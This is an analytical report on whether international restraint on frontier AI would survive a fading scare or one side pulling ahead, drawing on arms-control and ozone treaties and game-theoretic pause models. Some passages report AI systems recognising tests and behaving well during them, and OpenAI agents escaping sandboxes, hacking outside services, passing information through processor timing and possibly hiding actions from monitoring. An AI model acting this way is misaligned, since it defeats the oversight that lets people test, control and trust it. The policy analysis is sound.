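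The 1987 treaty that abolished medium-range missiles had a different weakness. Its ban had no end date, but it provided for only 13 years of on-site inspections, which stopped in 2001. American officials later said that Russia had begun testing a forbidden missile by 2008, which Russia denied. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, left in August, and tested a missile with a forbidden range 16 days later. Continued inspections might not have prevented this, since the inspectors visited only agreed sites. Both governments also objected that China and other countries could build these missiles freely.

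A standing body lets members raise complaints before they become reasons to leave. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, American and Soviet officials met privately in a Standing Consultative Commission, which could not punish violations. When the Americans objected in 1983 to a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, the Soviet government denied for years that it broke the treaty. In 1989, after relations had improved, it admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar. Other treaties give this role to an international organisation. According to *(Re)discovering the continent*, 63% of disarmament agreements formally involve one in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements.

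### Adjustable limits and penalties on outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. It first required a 50% cut in the main ones, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), by 1999. If members can't reach consensus, they can tighten the limits on chemicals already listed by a two-thirds vote, and the change binds everyone without new ratification. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in industrialised countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

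The protocol also bars members from trading the listed chemicals with countries that reject the limits. Like the penalty for leaving in the repeated game, this ban reduces what a defector can gain. No member has ever left, and Taiwan, which could not join because the United Nations does not recognise it as a state, adopted the limits largely to protect its exports.

Two things made the Montreal Protocol easier to keep than an arms treaty. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, expected to sell substitutes. The danger also came to look worse after 1987, as scientists confirmed that CFCs were causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, so members never had to vote on tightening limits while their fear was fading.

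### How New START ended

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year of the other's sites, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). The treaty had a ten-year term that could be extended by up to five years, and the two governments extended it by the full five years in 2021.

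The pandemic halted inspections under New START, and after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 they never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, alleging American breaches, but said it would stay within the treaty's limits. The treaty let either side withdraw with three months' notice but had no clause allowing suspension, and Washington called the move legally invalid. In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, Koremenos (2016) found that only 19% of agreements in her sample let members temporarily set their duties aside, while 70% let them withdraw. Russia in effect created its own escape clause, and the limits lasted three years longer than the checks on them.

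New START expired in February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia with no agreed limit on their long-range nuclear weapons for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein 2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over*, by the arms control specialists Lewis and Stein, mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the governments discussed a successor. Russia also offered to keep the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, much as both countries had kept to SALT II without ratifying it. After the six months, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Washington had declined because it wanted a better agreement that included China. A source told the newspaper that the two sides were not talking.

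On 20 October the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called for urgent talks and said they would have to take account of British and French weapons, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*. China thinks it is too early to join because its arsenal is much smaller. In November, Russia's military allies regretted that nobody had taken up Moscow's offer, as Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026) reported. Russia and the United States each now want other countries' weapons counted, so a deal between the two alone would not satisfy either of them.

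Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first meeting of the three countries' leaders in this format. They reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, a Russian state media report. They also promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. They announced no cuts, new limits, means of verification or timetable, according to Nanias (2026), in *Šen-čen*, a Slovak blog post that draws on news agencies.

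New START's rule on extension probably hastened its end. The treaty could continue past 2026 only if both governments reached a new agreement, and they were barely talking. If it had stayed in force until one of them withdrew, as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did, Washington would have had to give notice and state its reasons for leaving. It might well have withdrawn anyway, given that it had left three other arms control treaties since 2001.

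### Whether the terms do any of the work

In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that most treaties ask for little more than their members would have done anyway, so a good record of compliance is weak evidence that treaties are effective. A treaty that demands real change also tempts its members to cheat, so it needs correspondingly strong enforcement. By the same reasoning, a treaty with strict terms may last only because its members already intended to keep it, since a government that means to stay has no reason to refuse a long notice period.

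Helfer reports that Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, found exit clauses in 60% of a random sample of 142 treaties, mostly with six or twelve months' notice. More than half of the security agreements had no exit clause. Notice periods were longer in treaties whose members were tempted to cheat, and waiting periods were longer where there was a commitment problem.

If governments accepted strict terms only where those terms did not constrain them, long notice periods would be most common in treaties that were easy to keep. Koremenos and Nau found the opposite, which counts against the simplest version of the objection. Negotiators evidently believe that notice deters cheating, but the study does not test whether they are right, because it explains how governments choose terms and does not measure how long the treaties lasted. Koremenos argues in her later work that an agreement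 needs carefully designed terms to be self-enforcing, but whether notice deters cheating remains an open question.

Withdrawals are also concentrated in too few treaties to settle the matter. Among 5,416 multilateral treaties, Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004, all from just 191 treaties, or 3.5%. Some members were replacing an old treaty with a newer one, and others left to gain bargaining power and later came back.

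The cases suggest that treaty terms affect how restraint ends more than whether it ends. Japan, the United States and Russia all stopped accepting limits they had come to dislike, under treaties with quite different exit rules. But waiting periods gave Britain two years to prepare for the end of the naval limits, and kept the United States in the Paris Agreement until a president who wanted to stay had won office. Taiwan is the strongest evidence that a term can change behaviour. It had made no promise, so its behaviour cannot be explained as keeping one it would have kept anyway.

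### Terms for an agreement on AI

Finke asks how a treaty limiting frontier AI should end, and surveys how major arms and environmental treaties end. None of them sets conditions under which it would lapse entirely because it had achieved its purpose. They mostly provide for a member that wants to leave early.

Finke imagines an AI treaty that caps the computing power used to train a system, with the NATO countries and China as members and some weaker states outside. The members would raise the cap as the danger fell, but it would be hard to decide when it had fallen. Finke compares seven kinds of condition for raising the cap by how well they track the danger, how easily members could check them, how much freedom they leave to governments, and whether earlier treaties have used something similar. None both tracks the danger well and is easy to check. A fixed date is easy to check but has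 nothing to do with the danger. Progress in safety research tracks the danger better, but experts would argue about whether there had been enough. Years without an AI accident would be only weak evidence that the danger had fallen, since systems above the cap could still be dangerous.

Finke therefore recommends putting off the choice. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, and the members would have to approve them. The idea comes from the ozone treaties. A 1985 convention committed its members only to research, and the Montreal Protocol followed two years later. Finke's version would apply the limits from the start.

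A member could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Finke chose this period because developers have built a data centre for frontier AI in as little as four months, so a member that discovered an outsider building one would be free to respond by the time it was finished. Only about 28% of the 86 agreements have shorter notice periods. But the other members would also have only four months to respond to a member's withdrawal. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would not include a right to withdraw.

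Article XV of the draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of AI, would make leaving much harder. The treaty would have no end date. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, help inspectors certify that it could not build dangerous systems afterward. This would remove most of the gain from leaving lawfully, but a government determined to build those systems would have strong reason to ignore the clause, as North Korea ignored the notice period in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

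*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits on computing power that members could adjust after the agreement took effect, as members of the Montreal Protocol can. A council led by the United States and China would oversee the changes. Scher and colleagues accept that inspecting AI chips could leak sensitive information, the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

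Finke's five-year term has the same weakness as New START's. The agreement would end unless the members approved the new conditions or agreed to a two-year extension. Finke acknowledges that developers who expected it to lapse could spend the last year preparing to expand. If the original fear had faded by then, a government that wanted to resume could decline to agree, without having to withdraw or give a reason.

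## Whether AI restraint would last once a scare fades

Governments deciding whether to renew a limit five years after an AI scare would have to work out whether the danger had fallen or they had only stopped worrying about it. Each of the four ways a threat recedes has an equivalent in AI, and there is a fifth possibility, that the danger only looks smaller.

| What happens | Equivalent in AI | Whether the danger remains |
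|---|---|---|
| Defeat | Researchers solve the safety problem | No |
| Containment | Governments halt development | Yes, but the halt holds it back |
| New evidence | Engineers fix what caused the incidents | Perhaps, in other forms |
| Forgetting | Leaders and the public lose interest | Yes |
| False reassurance | Dangerous systems behave well during tests | Yes |

### How the danger could recede, or seem to

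Solving the safety problem would mean finding a reliable way to keep very capable systems under human control. Everyone could see in 1945 that Japan had surrendered, but experts might argue for years over whether AI safety had been solved. Finke expects that a survey of AI experts in the United States and China would now produce many contradictory answers. A council of experts could rule on the question, but governments might reject its ruling, because some would be more cautious than the council and others less cautious. A method that controlled one generation of systems might also fail with the next.

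A halt in development would leave the danger in place. A limit on computing power would not stop progress, because developers could keep improving their algorithms and training data. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability each year, then after three years under an unchanged limit, a developer could train a system that would have needed eight times the limit at the start. The danger would therefore have grown even though the members kept the agreement.

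People would keep using existing AI systems during a halt, so incidents would continue. Finke cites a database that lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them caused by malicious actors. A rise or fall in most such incidents would be poor evidence about loss of control. Someone who wanted to keep the halt in place could also stage incidents to make AI look dangerous.

Engineers usually fix whatever went wrong in an incident, and people can then disagree about whether the danger has gone. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes used the name Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. The pseudonymous writer Gwern saw in the reaction a lesson about warning shots, which are limited disasters that alert people to a larger danger. Gwern wrote that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because what one person takes as a warning another sees as an "easily patched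 minor bug". A reader quotes the remark in a comment on the online essay *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*.

Tests could mislead everyone at once if AI systems recognise them. In 2025 and 2026 researchers found that some frontier models could often tell a test from ordinary use, and *OpenAI's descent into slop*, an October 2025 Transformer newsletter, noted this of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the example from biology, a test that exposes a real danger nine times in ten cut the estimated chance of danger from 50% to 9% when nothing went wrong. If a dangerous AI system recognises half of such tests and behaves well during them, the test exposes it only 45% of the time, and a pass leaves a 35% chance that the system is dangerous. If it recognises nine tests in ten, a pass leaves a 48% chance, barely below the original 50%.

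Tests can also reassure people too early even without such behaviour. In one test Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a system, and none succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days.

### Whether stronger models keep the fear alive

AI developers keep producing more capable systems, and if each one renews the danger, fear of AI may never fade for long. A defeated army, by contrast, does not usually come back stronger every few months. OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives this view some support. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, the company's agents got past their restrictions in July and another of its models did so in September. OpenAI accepts that more capable models could find weaknesses its security teams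 have missed, the article reports.

New danger does not always bring new fear. If several stronger systems came out without a disaster, people might get used to them. Each stronger system would also make the next one look more profitable. In the repeated game, the payoff for breaking a limit alone (T) would rise while the payoff when both sides break it (P) fell, so the temptation to break the limit would grow along with the reason for having it. New dangers would also keep appearing only while development continued, so a halt that worked would stop the alarming new systems that had made governments want it.

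### Soares and his critics

Some of the people most afraid of AI expect a scare to change little. Nate Soares, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued this in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022). Early in 2021 he had advised people worried about AI to work on pandemic policy as practice. Only a few scientists wanted to do gain-of-function research, and a pandemic had just killed millions. Soares reasoned that if governments could not agree to ban that research, they would not agree to restrain AI, because enormous economic forces support AI and the case for expecting catastrophe from it is more abstract. By October 2022 he judged that campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing".

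He considered two replies. One is that AI may need only small and imprecise government action. He said he did not really understand this reply. The other is that sensible advisers will become more senior with time. He had some sympathy for this, but he thought anyone relying on it had to explain why such people would be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

Soares's example is weaker now that the American funding halt of 2025 has become a lasting ban. But the halt came more than five years after the pandemic began, which is longer than Finke's whole agreement would last. The halt and the ban also apply only to American federal money, while Soares was talking about a worldwide ban.

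One reader of the essay also objected that governments can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one, and that slowing the spread of nuclear weapons was probably harder than banning a few experiments on viruses would be. Another answered that Washington and Moscow both wanted to stop that spread and could pressure weaker states. A third cited the researcher Anders Sandberg's finding that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them". The arms control record gives this some support, since the agreements that outlived détente mostly required little of their signatories. By Sandberg's finding, AI would be very hard to ban, because companies and governments want it badly.

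Some readers disagreed with Soares's focus on governments. They thought a warning shot mainly affects companies and researchers, who may take safety more seriously even if governments do nothing. This is easier to check than his prediction about governments, because several companies have now had scares of their own.

### What a scare changes in a race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model of the race to build AI that matches all human abilities, and reaches a conclusion similar to Soares's through different reasoning. A simplified version of the model shows how.

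Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to build a dangerous system. The first to build it gains 10, and if both try, each has an even chance of being first. Once either has built it, there is a 20% chance of a disaster in which each developer loses D.

- If the rival is building, holding back is worth −0.2D and building is worth 5 − 0.2D. Building is better by 5, however bad the disaster would be.
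- If the rival is holding back, holding back is worth 0 and building is worth 10 − 0.2D. Building is better only if D is below 50.

A scare that raises both estimates of D from 10 to 200 doesn't stop a developer who expects the rival to go on. If each trusts the other to stop, however, the scare changes the payoff for building alone from a gain of 8 to a loss of 30. The gain of 8 returns when the scare fades and the estimates fall back to 10. A scare can therefore hold an agreement together but can't replace one, and the agreement is in danger once people forget.

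A scare can speed up the race if each side thinks its own system would be safer. Suppose a developer puts the chance of disaster at 10% for its own system and 20% for its rival's. If the rival is building, the developer's advantage from building too rises from 5.5 to 15 as D, the loss from a disaster, rises from 10 to 200. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made a similar argument in November 2026. He said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

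*Strategic Preemption* allows one exception. A disaster could be severe enough to make governments change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable for harm or the winner share its profits. In the example, splitting the prize equally would remove the gain of 5 from joining the race.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is more hopeful, citing the responses to the Cuban missile crisis and the September 11 attacks as signs that a great shock can bring deep and fairly quick cooperation between rivals. Both cases are better evidence that cooperation can be quick than that it can be deep. The hotline and the test ban soon followed the missile crisis, but the Soviet Union also expanded its arsenal, and Russia's intelligence sharing after 2001 quickly dwindled.

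If cooperation after a shock is quick but brief, it makes sense to use that time to build something lasting. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, another online essay, describes a "window of clarity" after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957. Congress passed a large education law in less than a year, and by 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation had tripled. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a study of how the world governs AI, makes the same point with larger disasters, since the League of Nations and the United Nations each took a world war to create.

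Sputnik is an awkward example for advocates of restraint, because the institutions that grew after it helped the United States compete. After a scare, governments adopt whichever plans are ready, and in 1957 those were plans for racing. The 1963 test ban is a better example, because the American and Soviet governments had been arguing about a ban for eight years and knew which version they could both accept.

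### From the pause letter to the Paris summit

OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in March 2023. That month the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk, but no leading laboratory announced a halt, and Musk launched his own AI company that July.

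Governments did respond to the alarm of that year. In November 2023 Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where the United States, China and more than 20 other countries signed a declaration that the most advanced systems could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States also set up AI safety institutes. By February 2025, when the third summit in the series met in Paris, the theme had changed from "AI Safety" to "AI Action". According to *Architecture Without an Architect?*, many attendees saw it more as a trade show promoting AI than as a forum on managing it. Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names that year.

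Nobody had shown that the danger was smaller, and the systems had become more capable, so the change looks more like the result of fading memory than of new evidence. Governments had also come to see more money in AI, which would have drawn their attention away from the danger even if they had remembered the warnings. The institutes survived, though, and kept testing models under their new names.

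California enacted SB 53 in autumn 2025, after the mood had changed. The law requires large developers to publish safety policies and, as Transformer stressed, to follow them, but a company can still rewrite its policy. Anthropic's 2023 policy included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. A new version without that pledge took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

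Anthropic's pledge was the closest thing the industry had to restraint agreed in advance, and it depended on the company's willingness to bear the burden alone. Anthropic gave it up five months before the scare of July 2026, so competition may have been a bigger reason than fading fear.

### OpenAI's two pauses

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also hacked four other services, which the company did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 20 July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research systems, and it shut down a service used for training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that some training later resumed under tighter security. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful actions, for two weeks on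 the newest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned runs on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

A halt like this can move work elsewhere instead of stopping it. In August, tests suggested that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, might have advanced hacking abilities. The following week, the computing power going to models of Astra's class fell by about 59%, but a rise of about 17% in the computing power going to OpenAI's other models offset most of that drop.

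Some of the new precautions stayed after the pauses ended. OpenAI raised its security standards for training and testing, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had also begun rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it will handle dangerous abilities in its models.

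On 20 September OpenAI found that a research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that the agents found unknown software flaws, escaped and reached the live internet. The Hans India reports that in one experiment they passed information between isolated environments through small differences in processor timing. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Its most advanced models now train offline, using stored copies of web pages.

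By the standards of the biology moratoria, this pause ended partly through learning. OpenAI ran an exercise that exposed some serious flaws, and a narrower rule replaced the halt. But OpenAI also judged the results. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on 22 October two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, disclosed further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. One of them could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

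The offline rule may be easier to drop than it looks. OpenAI called training without internet access "the responsible approach" given the current state of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), monitoring and internet security. If the company decides these have improved, it can reconnect its models without asking anyone.

Fading fear cannot explain why training resumed, because alarm was still high months later. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humanity could lose control of AI. VOA reported that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared it and called for an urgent pause in advanced development. OpenAI resumed because it thought its defences were good enough, and probably also because waiting was expensive. If a company halts for only 11 days while people are frightened, a halt that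 lasts years would need something besides fear.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have not halted any AI development, so only their channels for talks and one loose promise could outlast the scare. The talking began before the scare. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face incident, they agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports former American officials' view that such talks would give Washington insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities. Washington would still have that reason to talk after the fear faded, though it might also lead Beijing to say less.

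The talks became more concrete after the incident. Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, on 20 September, and the two sides proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). On 25 September, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' texts, which match almost word for word, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and the Chinese one keeps "AI".

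Neither text specifies what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that what each side would have to tell the other was also unclear. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that an agent breaking into websites in either country would be one likely trigger. He thinks each government would first need a system requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would treat research accidents separately from deliberate attacks, and thinks anything touching nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

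Triolo expects the channel to be useful in tense periods, but says its durability depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information. When Washington warned Moscow about terrorists, it was reporting someone else's plot and risked exposing little more than its sources. A government that reports an escaped AI agent may be admitting that one of its own companies failed and revealing what the agent can do. An AI channel might last, as the 1963 hotline did, if the messages are short and reveal little, but it would then be less helpful for understanding what went wrong.

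In November, Bessent said the two governments were still establishing the channel and that he expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, had suggested that the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

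The loose promise came out of a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that both leaders thought humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. VOA found that no written statement released after the talks included this. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* says the Chinese foreign ministry's account states only that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, without mentioning military limits. Xi and then-President Joe Biden had already agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more operations but is much vaguer. For instance, it doesn't specify whether a commander could approve a whole operation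 at once or would have to confirm each strike. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how it would work.

A promise to limit military AI is easy to keep while commanders do not trust machines to run a major attack, just as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was easy to keep while missile defences worked poorly. The promise may become harder to keep if AI lets one side act much faster than the other, an advantage China's armed forces have been seeking, according to Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Liao told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions must stay with people. He wants governments to work out how AI errors could start or widen a war, before a catastrophe forces them to.

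Frudd (2026) reported in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* that Trump said in November, after the summit, that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". In the week of the summit, his government tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported on 3 December that Trump and Xi would meet again within days, for the fourth time that year. The two countries' armed forces had been working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, but differing views within the American administration had slowed it.

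On 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, published essays urging more caution in developing AI. At a forum in Hong Kong that week, Chinese experts rejected slowing down, according to DonanımHaber's Turkish report *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, said that development mattered more than anything else and that limits should apply only to systems that might exceed their design or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, proposed treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reporting. Triolo thinks both countries need this kind of reporting at home before they can warn each other, so they may find it easier to agree on reporting incidents than on building less.

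## Whether AI restraint would last if one side pulled ahead

A government that still feared AI might stop holding back if it thought it could win the race, or that its rival was about to. On 8 September 2026 Bessent said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (The Straits Times, *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). He meant that even America's large defence budget would not protect the country. Powell argued that a rival's lead becomes dangerous when the rival could turn it into force at an acceptable cost. Bessent was in effect claiming that a large enough lead in AI would meet that condition.

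### Why a lead in AI might grow

Most technological leads shrink, because the side behind can copy the side ahead. An AI lead might grow instead, because AI systems can help build their successors. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, imagines progress from a system that automates machine-learning engineering to one that outperforms human scientists in every field. With the same computing power, research at the end is ten times as fast as at the start. The progress takes 18 months, about 15 for the first half and about three for the second, so a developer with a three-month lead could finish when its rival was only halfway.

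Economic growth could widen the gap further. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines AI workers making the American economy grow by 150% a year and the Chinese one by 100%. If the two started equal, America's would be about nine times the size of China's after ten years.

Nobody has seen growth of either kind, and there are reasons to doubt that a lead would last or matter much. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and says it may or may not widen. It also expresses doubt that AI will advance fast enough for eight months to bring dominance in everything else, since China makes more batteries, drones and industrial robots than the United States. Followers can also learn from leaders. American agencies said in September that Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens, the small units of text and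 data that models process, from American models since late 2024.

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, argues that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, whereas a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its owner too. Governments that believed this would have a strong reason to keep an agreement, but a government confident in its own safeguards would still be tempted to cheat.

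### How a pause could become harder to keep

Pulling ahead may become easier during a pause, even if neither side does so. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models an agreement between a leader and a follower to stop making AI more capable. His main concern is breakout, in which one side secretly or suddenly resumes the forbidden activity to gain a lead. The response window is the time the other side has to discover a breakout and respond before being overtaken.

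1. The follower starts six months behind. Its own research supplies only 19% of its initial progress, and the rest comes from learning what the leader has already done.
2. Both countries pause. If the follower cheats at once, it has less left to learn as it approaches the halted leader, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.
3. The agreement doesn't stop anyone from building data centres, and computing power doubles every six months. A breakout that starts later therefore goes faster. At month 12 of the pause the follower would need 8.61 months to catch up, and at month 24 only 5.74, although the gap between the two countries has not changed.
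4. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, an unanswered breakout 3.2, and an open race 1. If the leader discovers the breakout in time, it restarts its own programme and the follower gets 1. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if the leader has at least a 32% chance of discovering it in time.
5. As the window shrinks, the countries need more monitoring to keep that chance at 32%. Each pays for it, and neither will pay more than 1.5, the difference between cooperating and racing.

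| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost to each country of enough monitoring | What the agreement is worth after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the response window falls to 6.89 months. After that, each country could still detect cheating, but it would do better in an open race than in an agreement with enough monitoring to deter the other from cheating.

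Small changes move this date a long way. The agreement holds only until month 14.8 if the leader needs a month to restart its programme after discovering a breakout, and only until month 10.9 if computing power doubles every three months. Cheaper monitoring helps most. At half the cost, the agreement holds until month 31.8, after which the planned three-year pause would end before a breakout could succeed. At double the cost, the two countries would never sign. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argues that research and policy could soon lower both the costs of checking compliance and the security worries it raises, so governments may have some control over how long an agreement lasts.

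The countries can also make the agreement more valuable. In Gan's scenario, the follower normally does less safety research than the leader. If the agreement requires the follower to match the leader and inspectors check that it does, a catastrophe becomes less likely while both comply. In Gan's example, the chance falls from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting, and the agreement holds until month 25.5.

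### What the dates depend on

Gan chose the payoffs and says the values he gives to survival and to control over the other side are not based on evidence. The six-month lag, 12-month catch-up time and speed of progress are judgements from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, and he presents them as a scenario. Month 18.9 is therefore not a forecast of how long a treaty would last.

The payoffs also rest on the assumption that a country suffers a serious loss as soon as its rival passes the level at which it stopped. In Gan's own scenario, a follower could cheat from the first day, meet no response for three years and still finish second, because the leader restarts with far more computing power. Cheating benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance because the follower could attack while ahead.

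Gan also replaced the invented risks with the much larger ones his scenario implies, in which a race brings an 80% chance of catastrophe. A leader facing those odds would rather stay paused than restart in response to a breakout, so its threat to restart isn't believable and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes racing less dangerous, so the threat becomes believable after about six months. The agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Under a milder scenario, in which a race brings a 28% chance of catastrophe, the countries have so little to gain from cooperating that the agreement lasts about three days.

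The model leaves out false alarms and the danger that inspections reveal where to strike, which Coe and Vaynman emphasise. It also leaves out repeated renewals, which could make cooperation easier. But whatever numbers are used, the response window keeps shrinking as long as computing power grows and the follower can do some research of its own. A government that watched only the gap in abilities could wrongly believe it was as safe as on the day it signed.

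### Whether a close race favours a truce

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Lawfare), argue that rivals should be more willing to cooperate when they are evenly matched. They were responding to r1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that performed as well as some recent American models. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. Running might make sense for someone who starts half a mile from the finish while the opponent is ten miles away, but two runners at the same starting line should agree to cancel the race.

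They also consider races with "momentum", in which each further step ahead is worth more than the last. When two countries are nearly level, a small step gains either one little, particularly since the other can match it. A country already well ahead gains a lot from another step, so it should race harder. If they are right, an agreement between equals is in danger once one country gets ahead, even if neither has changed its mind about the risks of AI.

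Gan seems to reach the opposite conclusion, because in his model more similar rivals have less time to respond to a breakout. A follower that has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The two countries could never begin an agreement at the cost he usually assumes, but they could at half that cost.

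If the two sides are exactly equal, any secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead, so the time the other side has to respond depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a lead of six months' progress is enough, no agreement can start. If it takes 12 months' progress, an agreement holds until month 12.4.

These arguments mostly answer different questions. Goldstein and Salib explain when two governments would want a truce, while Gan asks whether policing one would be practical. Evenly matched rivals could both want an agreement that neither could trust. Goldstein and Salib also see the problem of secret racing, and they propose a joint American and Chinese laboratory that stays ahead of every other project, so that neither country would have to watch the other projects so closely.

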